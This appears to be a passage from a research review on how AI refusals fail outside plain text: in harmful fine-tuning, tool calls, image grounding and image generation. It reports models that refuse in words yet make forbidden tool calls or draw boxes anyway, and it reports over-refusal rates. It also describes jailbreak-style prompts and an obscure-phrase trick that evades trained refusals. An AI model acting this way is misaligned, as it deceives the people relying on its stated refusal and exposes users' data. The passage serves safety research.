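| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 30.8 | 84.2 |
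| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.4 | 37.9 | 65.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 | 53.0 | 73.0 |

The average is 52%. Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of general harmful requests. The difference is not clear evidence that the model refuses less often when asked for code, because the requests were not matched and Tian and colleagues also counted answers that engaged with a request without clearly severe harm. Changing only the benchmark moved Llama 3.1's rate from 25% to 78%, so the wording and severity of the requests could account for much of the difference.

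Tian and colleagues mainly wanted to protect models from customers who upload harmful training data. Fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples raised average compliance on the three benchmarks from 52% to 95%. The examples did not need to involve code. In Qwen2.5-Coder, general harmful data weakened refusal of malicious-code requests more than either of two datasets about cyberattacks did.

Their defence, SafeHold, adds two terms to the training loss, both calculated on the same eight harmful prompts:

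$$L = L_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\, L_{\text{first}} + 1.0\, L_{\text{refusal}}$$

The term $L_{\text{first}}$ keeps the probabilities for the first token of the reply close to those of the original model. The term $L_{\text{refusal}}$ trains the model to write a fixed refusal in full. With both terms, compliance was 23%, well below that of the unmodified models. It was 72% with only the first term and 43% with only the second. Combining the first term with training on just the opening token of the refusal gave 62%.

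Those differences are consistent with Qi and colleagues' account, in which safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal for 32 requests, but 22 of the replies went on to give harmful content.

The 23% figure is probably optimistic. Halving the weight on $L_{\text{refusal}}$ reportedly raises average compliance to about 49%, and doubling the weight raises compliance to about 38%. A provider that could not tune the weight against the right benchmarks might get much less protection. Over-refusal was low, at 2.7% of XSTest's safe prompts. The undefended models refused 59% of them, which is odd for models trained only to comply and suggests that the harmful training also damaged them in other ways.

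### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A developer gives a model tools by describing each one's name, purpose and arguments in the prompt. The model can then write a call, such as one that looks up patient 12345. A program runs the call and returns the result, and the model continues. A single reply can contain both prose and a call, so a model can refuse a request in the prose and still carry it out through the call.

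Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens. Their GAP benchmark gives a model a job in one of six regulated fields, such as finance or medicine, with mock tools that return invented records. In February 2026 they tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) on seven harmful scenarios per field, most of which used jailbreak techniques. Fixed rules determined whether a call was forbidden. An interaction counted as a GAP case if the model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final text.

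In one condition, the system prompt told the models to verify that any action was authorised before calling a tool. Every model still produced GAP cases, with 219 in roughly 4,500 interactions. In 167 of them, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Nearly half came from the legal scenarios, where words such as "privilege" may readily prompt a refusal in text.

The rate of about 5% is a share of all interactions, most of which contained no refusal that an action could contradict. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 interactions in which its text refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. Under the safety prompt, the rate among interactions with a refusal ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

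Some of these cases are less damning because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that followed the last tool call. A model could have fetched confidential records, seen what they were and then declined to pass them on. That still breaks the rules, but it differs from announcing a refusal and making the call anyway. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports cases of this more serious kind. Seven small open models received harmful requests together with a web address to consult, and 33.6% of their calls to fetch the page came with a written refusal in the same turn.

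The GAP results also show that models are hard to compare when they use tools at different rates. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of its interactions. Among interactions with at least one call, all six models were safe in only 11% to 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mostly from avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, because not calling a tool is also how a model declines, and leaving out the interactions without calls removes its successful refusals. Distinguishing refusal from a general reluctance to use tools requires knowing how often the model uses them for legitimate requests.

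### The same request with and without tools

GAP cases compare words and actions within one interaction, so they don't show what the model would have done with the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* by extending the matched pair to three versions of each request, one as plain chat, one with tools available, and one with tools and a more insistent, jailbreak-style prompt.

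Gupta and colleagues' benchmark covers finance, healthcare, education and law. It combines these four domains with four request styles, three system prompts, two wordings, three modes, and harmful and benign versions, for 576 combinations. Each combination has four prompts, for a total of 2,304, including 384 harmful triples. Each domain has five tools and five forbidden actions, or 20 of each overall. The rules that detect forbidden actions inspect only the tool call. One rule fires if the call requests protected health information, and another if it omits a required approval or fills that field with something like "skip_approval". The rules fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of benign requests.

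The main measure is conditioned divergence. Let $T_R$ be the set of triples in which the model refused the chat version. Then for tool mode $m$,

$$\Delta_m = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \text{the call in mode } m \text{ is unsafe}\}|}{|T_R|}$$

If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in chat but makes unsafe calls on 20 of those 80 when it has tools, its divergence is 25%, whatever it does with the other 20 requests. Divergence differs from the refusal gap because it does not count a reply as a failure if the model neither refuses nor makes a call.

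The table gives percentages for the five models. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Divergence, normal | Divergence, insistent | Unsafe calls if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 65.7 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 48 |
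| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 14 |

Llama and Qwen3 were less likely to make an unsafe tool call on requests they had refused in chat. Llama was about half as likely to make one on those requests as on the others. The difference was small for Qwen3, which made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused and 62% of the others. The two models refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen3's divergence was more than twice as high, so a chat refusal rate is a poor guide to how two models compare once they have tools.

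Command R's low divergence should be interpreted as cautiously as Claude's low rate of forbidden calls. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It used tools on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Across the five models, 11% to 59% of harmful requests led to a tool call, and 73% to 100% of those calls were unsafe.

The system prompt affected divergence more than the insistent wording did. A prompt asking for caution cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Qwen3's only fell from 63% to 39%. A prompt encouraging tool use raised divergence in Mistral and Command R but not in the other three models.

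The triples are not perfectly matched. The chat versions never mention tools, while the versions with tools often name the one to use. Some of the chat refusals may also reflect inability as well as safety, such as when a model with no access to student records is asked to retrieve one.

### Seeing a tool and being told to use it

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated several of these factors. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and varied only the surrounding instructions and tools, not the wording of the tasks. In the conditions with tools, they counted a model as complying if it called the function needed for the harmful task. The table shows refusal rates in percent for four of the models.

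| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | gpt-oss 20B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 94.1 | 96.8 | 99.8 | 93.5 |
| Told it is an agent, no tools | 96.3 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 94.0 |
| Tools visible, told to answer in prose | 55.1 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 87.1 |
| Tools visible, told to call one | 9.6 | 29.5 | 79.4 | 78.0 |

Telling the models that they were agents made almost no difference to refusal. Showing them the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, although the prompt asked for an answer in English. Telling them to make the call lowered it further, by as much as 52 points in Qwen3 32B. As in Epifantsev and colleagues' test with single letters, an instruction to use a particular output form competes with refusal.

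Visible tools account for 23% to 62% of the total drop, so the instruction explains only part of it. A language model judged the chat replies, while a parser checked for calls in the conditions with tools. The parser would count a harmful answer in prose as a refusal, so the measured drop is probably smaller than the real one.

### The refusal signal during tool use

To look for an internal cause, Gupta and colleagues extracted a refusal direction for each model from the chat prompts and measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations along it just before the reply. This refusal activation was significantly lower in four of the five models when the prompt included tools, but hardly changed in Llama.

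Lower activation was also associated with unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, so a monitor could use activation to help detect them. An AUC of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen unsafe call has lower activation than a randomly chosen safe outcome 80% of the time.

To test whether the drop causes the unsafe calls, the team restored the signal. With $\hat{r}$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $a_{\text{chat}}$ as the activation for the matched chat prompt, they replaced the model's internal state $x$ with

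$$x' = x + (a_{\text{chat}} - x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

The table shows what percentage of unsafe calls this prevented, how much of that percentage came from the model making no call, and what share of the remaining calls were still unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Of which no call | Remaining calls unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 15 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 13 | 93 |
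| Command R 7B | 34 | 29 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90 | 87 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 9 | 96 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the direction affects whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. They treat the missing calls as a limitation, but making no call is the right outcome for many of these requests. If someone asks for a privileged legal file without permission, there may be no safe call to make. The more serious problem is that the direction also suppresses useful calls. Pushing Llama far enough along it to cut unsafe calls from 52% to 2% also cut tool use on benign requests from 93% to 12%. A gentler push in Mistral lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing benign use.

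Outside Gemma, at least two thirds of the unsafe calls remained after the signal was restored. One reason may be that the direction was poor. Erasing it should reduce refusal in chat, and it did in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but it increased refusal in Qwen3 and Gemma. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that erasing it leaves ordinary text largely unaffected. Llama's figures are also unstable. Its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main test but between 45% and 61% in these smaller samples before the interventions.

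The drop in activation may not be specific to refusal either. Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools shifted activations along the direction for harm, but no more than along random directions. Harmful and benign tasks remained distinguishable, but the threshold for refusal rose. In chat, the models refused even tasks that registered as only mildly harmful, while with tools they mostly refused only tasks that registered as much more harmful. In the invented example for low-resource languages, by contrast, the threshold stayed the same. Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training raises the threshold.

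Training a model to refuse in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls, which would not be expected if calls had their own separate controls. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless answers, with no tool calls in the data. Harmful calls fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and these models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of benign requests. The method was not dependable, since two of the other models stopped using the tool on benign requests, one got stuck repeating tool-call tokens, and one lost about a fifth of its benign calls. The team trained each model only once, so the results are preliminary.

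### Is refusal the right test for an action?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, object to the whole approach. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold them. A command to delete a user account is different. The same string is routine if an administrator ordered it and harmful if nobody with the right to do so did. In their notation, an action $a$ is within bounds only if

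$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

where $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that the action uses and $A$ is the authority that the user granted. They argue that the model never sees $A$, so no amount of training on inputs and outputs can teach it to respect the limit. Refusal is also too coarse, because the safe response is often to do the task with narrower access. They would have a separate program check each call against the granted permissions.

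The paper adds that safety training can backfire. In earlier work it cites, a model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents deleted accounts in 78% of attacks that lacked the usual warning signs, while the original model refused in the example the paper describes. The trained models also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original.

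The tool studies contradict part of this argument. Many of Gupta and colleagues' prompts make the lack of authority explicit. One is an instruction to pull a patient's record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do so, then retrieved the record, including protected information. Hidden permissions therefore cannot explain why models refuse a request in chat but carry it out with tools. Permissions can also go into the prompt. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a system prompt instruction to verify authorisation, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of interactions, up from 31%.

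Other cases support Li and Zhao. In one prompt, the user claims to be a senior physician with override access. The resulting call is a violation under the rules, but in a real hospital that would depend on whether the claim was true, which the model cannot check. In the GAP tests, Claude once identified a manipulation attempt but still requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The controls blocked the requests in that run, but without them the same decision would have exposed the credentials.

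The GAP results on enforcement also support using an outside check. Blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them, but it reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. Models attempted forbidden calls often enough that a developer would take a considerable risk by relying on the model alone.

However, a permission check would have missed most of the harm in Nawal and colleagues' experiment. Fetching a public web page requires no special permission, but on average across the seven models, 74.5% of the answers that followed a fetch were harmful. Mistral 7B rarely fetched anything and still gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests. The harm was in the text of the answers, for which refusal is the appropriate safeguard.

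## Points and boxes on images

Many vision-language models can answer a question about a photograph by marking a place in it with a point or a bounding box (a rectangle around an object), which researchers call grounding. Like a tool call, a box often goes to a program instead of a person. In *Towards GUI Agents* (2026), a model that operates a computer writes strings such as "lclick [42,180,120,250]", and the computer clicks inside that rectangle. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* documentation, developers can pass a model's coordinates directly to a robot's control software.

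Models that refuse to answer a harmful question in words often answer it by drawing a box on an image. Shayegani and colleagues found this in all five models and all three kinds of harm they tested. They also trained two of the models to refuse to answer in either form, and varied the training data to find out what caused the change in their behavior.

### How models write coordinates

The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes some models that write coordinates as ordinary digits and others that round them to a fixed set of levels. Each level can then have its own token. *Kosmos-2* (2023) divided the image into a grid and added a location token for each cell to the vocabulary, so that two tokens define a box by its opposite corners. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) instead repurposed the last 1,000 tokens of Qwen2.5-VL's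 vocabulary, one for each coordinate value from 0 to 999.

A newer design does without coordinates. Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, added a token that selects a patch of the image. When the model writes this token, the system turns its internal state into a vector $q$ and compares it with a vector $k_i$ for each patch:

$$s_i = \frac{k_i \cdot q}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Here $M$ is the length of the vectors. The model picks the patch with the highest score, and two more tokens narrow the choice to a spot about 5 pixels wide. In an early version, the model had to pick a patch once it had written the first token, even if none fitted, and it sometimes marked far too many points. The team therefore added one more vector, meaning "no more points", which is scored alongside the patches and lets the model stop. They did not design it for safety.

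All five models that Shayegani and colleagues tested write coordinates as text, so a missing exit cannot explain their failures.

### The same question in words and as a box

The 15,401 matched pairs come from three benchmarks. VLSU supplied 659 requests in which a harmless photograph and a question combine into something harmful, such as asking which part of a room would let someone inject drugs without staff noticing. BBQ-V supplied 14,578 questions that invite a stereotype, such as which people in a street scene use drugs. The other 164 come from Asimov-2.0, a benchmark in which *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) pairs robot safety rules with images. Shayegani and colleagues reversed each rule to make a harmful request, such as asking which object would roll off a conveyor belt and hit someone.

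The model received only the question in the text version, and the same question inside its usual instructions for producing points or boxes in the grounding version. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every answer, and for grounding it received the image with the model's marks drawn on it. Each entry below gives the percentage of harmful requests refused in text, then in grounding.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B | Mean |
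|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU (direct harm) | 93.6 / 74.1 | 56.8 / 7.7 | 45.3 / 1.6 | 78.0 / 9.7 | 41.0 / 3.9 | 62.9 / 19.4 |
| BBQ-V (bias) | 88.9 / 40.9 | 73.4 / 5.3 | 42.3 / 21.8 | 88.8 / 15.0 | 86.1 / 0.6 | 75.9 / 16.7 |
| Asimov-2.0 (physical harm) | 86.0 / 39.6 | 27.4 / 3.7 | 39.6 / 12.2 | 45.7 / 4.9 | 20.1 / 3.0 | 43.8 / 12.7 |

VisionReasoner has the largest gap, 85.5 points on BBQ-V. The paper describes Claude's gap on VLSU as the smallest, which is true in relative terms because Claude refused about four fifths as often in grounding as in text. In points, VisionReasoner's gap on Asimov-2.0 is slightly smaller (17.1 compared with 19.5), but only because that model refused so little in text.

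The Asimov-2.0 averages understate the problem for the most serious requests. Most of the requests would damage the robot or property, and it is less obvious that a model should refuse those. Of the requests that would hurt a person, Qwen3-VL refused 91.7% in text and 2.8% in grounding.

Inaccurate pointing is unlikely to have created the gap, because marks on irrelevant objects counted as refusals. A near miss can also do what the request asked. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary requests on a code-sharing site and an online shop, then executed the models' predicted clicks. Of Qwen3-VL-8B's clicks that missed the intended box, 17.6% on the code-sharing site and 29.7% on the shop had the same effect as hitting it, often because another link led to the same page.

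The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is a weaker point because it also wrote the VLSU and Asimov-2.0 pairs, did the quality control, and was one of the five models tested. It gave its own grounding answers some of the lowest refusal rates, so it shows no obvious favouritism. Judging errors would have to be very large to produce gaps of this size, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

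### Offering the models a way to refuse

The models could have written a refusal, but their grounding instructions called for coordinates and included no alternative. To test whether this mattered, Shayegani and colleagues tried two system prompts on the four models that accept them. The generic prompt was an instruction not to help with dangerous or unethical requests. The placeholder prompt also allowed the model to refuse by returning dummy coordinates, either the point [0,0] or the box [0,0,1,1], in the top-left corner of the image. The next table gives the refusal gap in percentage points, calculated from the published rates, with no system prompt and with the placeholder prompt.

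| Model | VLSU | BBQ-V | Asimov-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.5 → 5.9 | 48.0 → 23.7 | 46.4 → 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.1 → 27.3 | 68.1 → 60.2 | 23.7 → 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 → 59.0 | 73.8 → 83.7 | 40.8 → 70.1 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 37.1 → 52.5 | 85.5 → 89.8 | 17.1 → 42.1 |

The prompt narrowed the gap in both closed models but did not close it. In Claude, most of the improvement came from the general instruction, and offering dummy coordinates added little except on Asimov-2.0. The gap mostly widened in the open models because the instructions raised refusal rates much more in text than in grounding. With the generic prompt, for example, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on Asimov-2.0 rose from 45.7% to 97.0% in text and from 4.9% to 8.5% in grounding.

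The placeholder prompt, an instruction about coordinates, also made Qwen3-VL refuse more harmless requests, mainly in text, even though text answers use no coordinates. Its refusal rate on harmless VLSU requests rose from 0% to 43.7% in text, but only from 1.0% to 2.3% in grounding.

### A habit of always drawing a box

Part of the problem may be unrelated to harm, because many models also draw a box when no object matches the description. *GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on descriptions with a deliberate error, so that nothing in the image matched. Sixteen models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, declined 0% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 7.0% of the time. The errors were subtle. On an easier set of mismatched descriptions, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 30.5% of the time, so it can decline when asked for a box but seldom does.

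Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, attribute this to standard training, which uses only objects that are present in the image. A random box will sometimes overlap the target, while "None" is always wrong, so the model learns to draw a box every time. Some researchers write the same assumption into their prompts. In the pointing benchmark *Point-It-Out* (2025), the prompt for Qwen forbids the answer "there are none" on the grounds that the object always exists.

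Training by trial and error does not easily break the habit. In the method that Yang and colleagues started from, the model makes several attempts at each example, and training reinforces attempt $i$ according to how its reward $r_i$ compares with the average $\bar{r}$:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

(This leaves out a scaling factor.) If every attempt draws a box around a missing object, every reward is zero, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore forced the model to write "There are none" in at least one attempt. Declining is easier than finding an object, so they also had to stop the model from declining too often. When the object was present, the reward was 1 for a good box, 0 for a poor box and −1 for "None".

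The same difficulty could arise in reward-based safety training. VisionReasoner refused 0.6% of the BBQ-V grounding requests, so most batches of attempts would contain no refusal to reinforce.

Habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Claude refused 74.1% of the VLSU grounding requests. The grounding prompts also told the models to use a particular format, and such instructions lowered refusal in the experiments with single letters and tool calls. The matched pairs cannot separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of a lack of safety training in that format.

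### Arguing for refusal, then complying

VisionReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a box. On BBQ-V, the reasoning supported refusal in 64.5% of cases, but the model then marked a target in more than 99%. It had apparently identified the problem in most of these requests and drew the box anyway. Similarly, some models refuse in words while making a forbidden tool call.

This happened mainly with stereotypes. The reasoning argued for refusal in only 12.5% of cases on VLSU and 3.0% on Asimov-2.0, so for most direct and physical harm the model went along with the request from the start. The judge also defined refusal broadly, counting any reasoning that flagged the request as harmful or hedged strongly enough to form no harmful plan. Some of the 64.5% may therefore be cases where the model doubted which person to choose.

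The mismatch seems much rarer when the answer is text. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) graded reasoning and answers separately on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 1.3% of responses combined safe reasoning with an unsafe answer. The models and requests were different, so this is a loose comparison. A harmless example from Li and colleagues suggests that having to output a box contributes to the mismatch. Asked to find a boy in black trousers, a large Qwen3-VL model wrote that the only similar child was wearing blue shorts and that the description might be wrong, then put a box around that child.

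### Which safety data carries over

Shayegani and colleagues' main training mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B was small. It had 120 refusals of harmful requests, 100 in grounding form and 20 in text. It also had 1,400 harmless requests, many on sensitive topics, paired with the original model's correct answers. Another 1,548 examples were ordinary grounding tasks to preserve the model's accuracy.

To find out which part of the mixture mattered, the team retrained the original model on two reduced versions. Both kept all the ordinary grounding tasks. Of the safety data, one kept only the text examples (20 refusals and 1,000 harmless requests), and the other kept only the grounding examples (100 refusals and 400 harmless requests). The table gives refusal rates in percent on VLSU, BBQ-V and Asimov-2.0, in that order. The last column gives over-refusal on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with images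 that may look dangerous, which the model answers in text.

| Safety data in training | Grounding refusal | Text refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9 | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7 | 15.3 |
| Full mixture | 96.5 / 92.8 / 68.9 | 92.9 / 93.0 / 79.9 | 24.7 |
| Text form only | 1.8 / 0.0 / 3.0 | 86.5 / 88.3 / 63.4 | 27.3 |
| Grounding form only | 94.2 / 91.7 / 71.3 | 95.6 / 96.3 / 84.8 | 55.0 |

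Training on safety data in text form made the model refuse more often in text on VLSU and Asimov-2.0, but less often in grounding on every benchmark. Training on safety data in grounding form raised refusal in both text and grounding. This supports the view that the gap in refusal between the two exists because the original safety training didn't cover grounding.

But the comparison is uneven, because the text version had 20 refusals, all about direct harm, while the grounding version had 100 that also covered bias. Shayegani and colleagues reply that 20 were enough to raise refusal in text, so quantity alone does not explain the lack of transfer. The 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks could also be why grounding refusal fell below its starting level, since each one trains the model to respond with coordinates. The team did not test this by training a version on those tasks alone.

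A few text refusals did not carry over to boxes in this experiment, but many more might. Nawal and colleagues' 80 written refusals reduced harmful tool calls in some models. However, the original Qwen3-VL already refused most VLSU and BBQ-V requests in text, and whatever training produced those refusals had done little to make its boxes safer.

The evidence for transfer from grounding to text is firmer. Another version of Qwen3-VL was trained on 300 refusals, all in grounding form, and its text refusal rate on Asimov-2.0 rose from 45.7% to 88.4%. Its training data also included 1,000 harmless text requests, and its over-refusal rate on MOSSBench was only 27.0%. The 55.0% over-refusal rate in the table therefore probably comes from leaving out the harmless text requests rather than from the grounding refusals.

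The harmless requests were essential for grounding too. Without them, the model refused every harmless BBQ-V grounding request. When the team removed both the harmless grounding requests and the ordinary grounding tasks, the model refused at least 98.8% of harmful grounding requests. But its success rate on ordinary pointing tasks fell from 65.5% to 6.7%, because it had mostly stopped producing boxes, and the judge counted its empty answers as refusals.

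### Plain and placeholder refusals

The team trained two versions of each model, which refuse in different ways. One gives a plain refusal, which is a sentence in place of the coordinates. The other gives a placeholder refusal, which keeps the expected format but puts dummy coordinates in the box. Qwen3-VL puts the reason for refusing in the box's text label, and VisionReasoner puts it in its reasoning. The table shows both versions of each model.

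| Percentage | Qwen3-VL: original | Plain | Placeholder | VisionReasoner: original | Plain | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding refusal, VLSU | 9.7 | 96.5 | 98.6 | 3.9 | 97.4 | 94.5 |
| Grounding refusal, BBQ-V | 15.0 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 0.6 | 95.8 | 83.8 |
| Grounding refusal, Asimov-2.0 | 4.9 | 68.9 | 89.6 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 72.6 |
| Over-refusal, MOSSBench | 15.3 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
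| Success on pointing tasks | 65.5 | 65.4 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 63.5 |

Neither format is clearly safer. The plain version did better in VisionReasoner, where only the format differed. The placeholder version of Qwen3-VL did better on Asimov-2.0, but it was also trained on more refusals.

The choice between a plain refusal and a placeholder depends largely on the program that receives the answer. A person can easily understand a plain refusal, but a program that expects coordinates may fail on it. Such a program can read a placeholder such as [0,0,1,1], but unless it is built to recognise the placeholder as a refusal, it will treat it as a real location, and an agent might click there. A robot controller would similarly need to interpret the placeholder point as "stay still" and not "move to the corner".

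Placeholder training also brought VisionReasoner's answers closer to its reasoning. On BBQ-V after this training, the reasoning supported refusal in 94.6% of cases and the model refused in 83.8%, narrowing the gap from about 64 points to about 11. The gap can't be measured after plain training, which removed the separate reasoning.

The Asimov-2.0 results matter most for transfer, because the team used no robot data in training. The plain version of Qwen3-VL refused 97.2% of the grounding requests that would hurt a person, 64.0% of those that would damage property and 59.0% of those that would damage the robot. Training on VLSU alone gave 82.9% across Asimov-2.0, compared with 68.9% for the full mixture and 25.6% for bias data alone. Training to refuse direct harm evidently transfers to physical harm much better than training to refuse stereotyping does.

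The repair can make a model refuse harmless requests. After it, the plain version of Qwen3-VL refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. On the harmless VLSU and BBQ-V requests, which resembled the training data, no repaired model refused more than 5.3%. The team repaired only two models, both small and open, so it is unclear whether so little data would be enough to repair a model like Claude or Gemini.

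Jindal and colleagues provide some independent support. They asked models to point at objects that a robot could handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight. The models broke these limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The team then trained a Google robotics model on 200 examples with written reasoning, and used reinforcement learning to penalise points on forbidden objects. Its violation rate fell below that of every other model, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. The team identified violations using human-drawn boxes, so the result does not depend on a judge model. But some violations were probably misjudgements of weight or grip rather than failures to refuse.

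### What changes inside the model

Shayegani and colleagues also calculated each model's refusal direction $r$ from text prompts and measured how far along it each request lay at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. With the average for harmless text prompts, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, at 0 and the average for harmful ones at 1, the position of an activation $x$ is

$$P(x) = \frac{(x - \mu_{\text{harmless}}) \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

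In the original VisionReasoner, harmful grounding requests had an average position of 0.08 and harmless ones 0.04, so the model barely separated them along this direction. Training on plain refusals raised these averages to 0.49 and 0.11. In Qwen3-VL, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.56 for harmful requests and from 0.15 to 0.25 for harmless ones. In both models, training moved harmful requests much further than harmless ones, as expected if the models had learned to be selective.

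This is weaker evidence about the cause than the training experiments provide. The team did not test whether adding or erasing the direction changed refusal, which Gupta and colleagues did test for tool calls. Also, only the grounding prompts end with format instructions, so this difference in wording may explain some of the original difference between the two forms.

### Coordinates as new tokens

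None of these results show what happens when coordinates have their own tokens. Molmo2 and MolmoPoint would make a good comparison, since Clark and colleagues trained MolmoPoint-8B with nearly the same data and procedure as Molmo2-8B but replaced its written coordinates with the new tokens. Molmo2-8B, one of the five models in the safety study, refused only 1.6% of the VLSU grounding requests in its original form, so new tokens could hardly lower the refusal rate further. A more informative test would be to train both models on the same text refusals, compare how many harmful points each still produced, and then repeat the training with refusals in grounding form. MolmoPoint could learn to use "no more points" as its refusal, while Molmo2 would have to write a sentence or dummy coordinates.

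## Generated images

A model can decline to draw something only before the image begins, because every token it produces after that is a piece of the image and none can express a refusal. In many systems, the program running the model, rather than the model, starts the image, so the model cannot decline at all.

Training on about a hundred written refusals can teach a model to refuse image requests, if the model can choose between writing and drawing. But in the one experiment that tested this closely, the model mostly failed to refuse when a request used an obscure name for the forbidden subject. Commercial products refuse some image requests, but those refusals seem to come from software around the model.

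### How a unified model makes a picture

A unified multimodal model reads and generates both text and images. Some of these models represent an image as a sequence of tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a learned codebook, as with speech codes, but represents a small patch of the image. The language model predicts these numbers one at a time, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

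For example, *Liquid* (2024) adds 8,192 image tokens, one for each entry in the codebook, to Gemma 7B, a language model with 256,000 text tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32 codes, or 1,024 tokens. Janus-Pro also combines a pretrained language model with a codebook (*AR-RAG*, 2025).

Other unified models represent images as continuous values. According to *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), Transfusion and Show-o2 generate text one token at a time but produce images by diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. Harmon starts from a masked image representation and fills it in over several rounds. A separate decoder then converts the result to pixels.

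### The start-of-image token

Models that mix text and image tokens need a marker for where an image begins. Liquid's training sequences consist of text, a start-of-image token, the image codes and an end-of-image token. If the model has to write the start-of-image token itself, it can write a refusal instead.

In Janus-Pro's standard mode for generating images, the program inserts the start-of-image token at the beginning of the reply. The model can then only continue the image, so its likelihood of refusing no longer matters, as in the invented example of forced output. Harmon's image generator always outputs an image, so *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson et al., 2025) excluded it from the refusal experiment and used Janus-Pro without the inserted token.

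### Teaching Janus-Pro to refuse

The experiment used feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. Aerni and colleagues imagined a provider that trains its model to refuse requests for pictures of feet, unaware that the model has learned to draw feet under an obscure name. A model could learn such a name from code words on an internet forum.

The researchers trained Janus-Pro in two stages, updating only its language model. In the first stage, they used 50 photographs to teach it to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", a phrase with fewer than ten results on Google. They mixed in 32 other images for each photograph to preserve the model's general drawing ability. In the second stage, they trained it to answer 110 requests for feet, including deliberate misspellings, with a one-sentence refusal, and 110 harmless requests with a short written acceptance followed by the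 start-of-image token.

The team repeated the training with three random seeds, then gave each model two prompts with the ordinary word and two with the obscure phrase, 512 times each. On average, the models refused 89% of the requests with the ordinary word and 24% of those with the obscure phrase. They never refused a harmless request.

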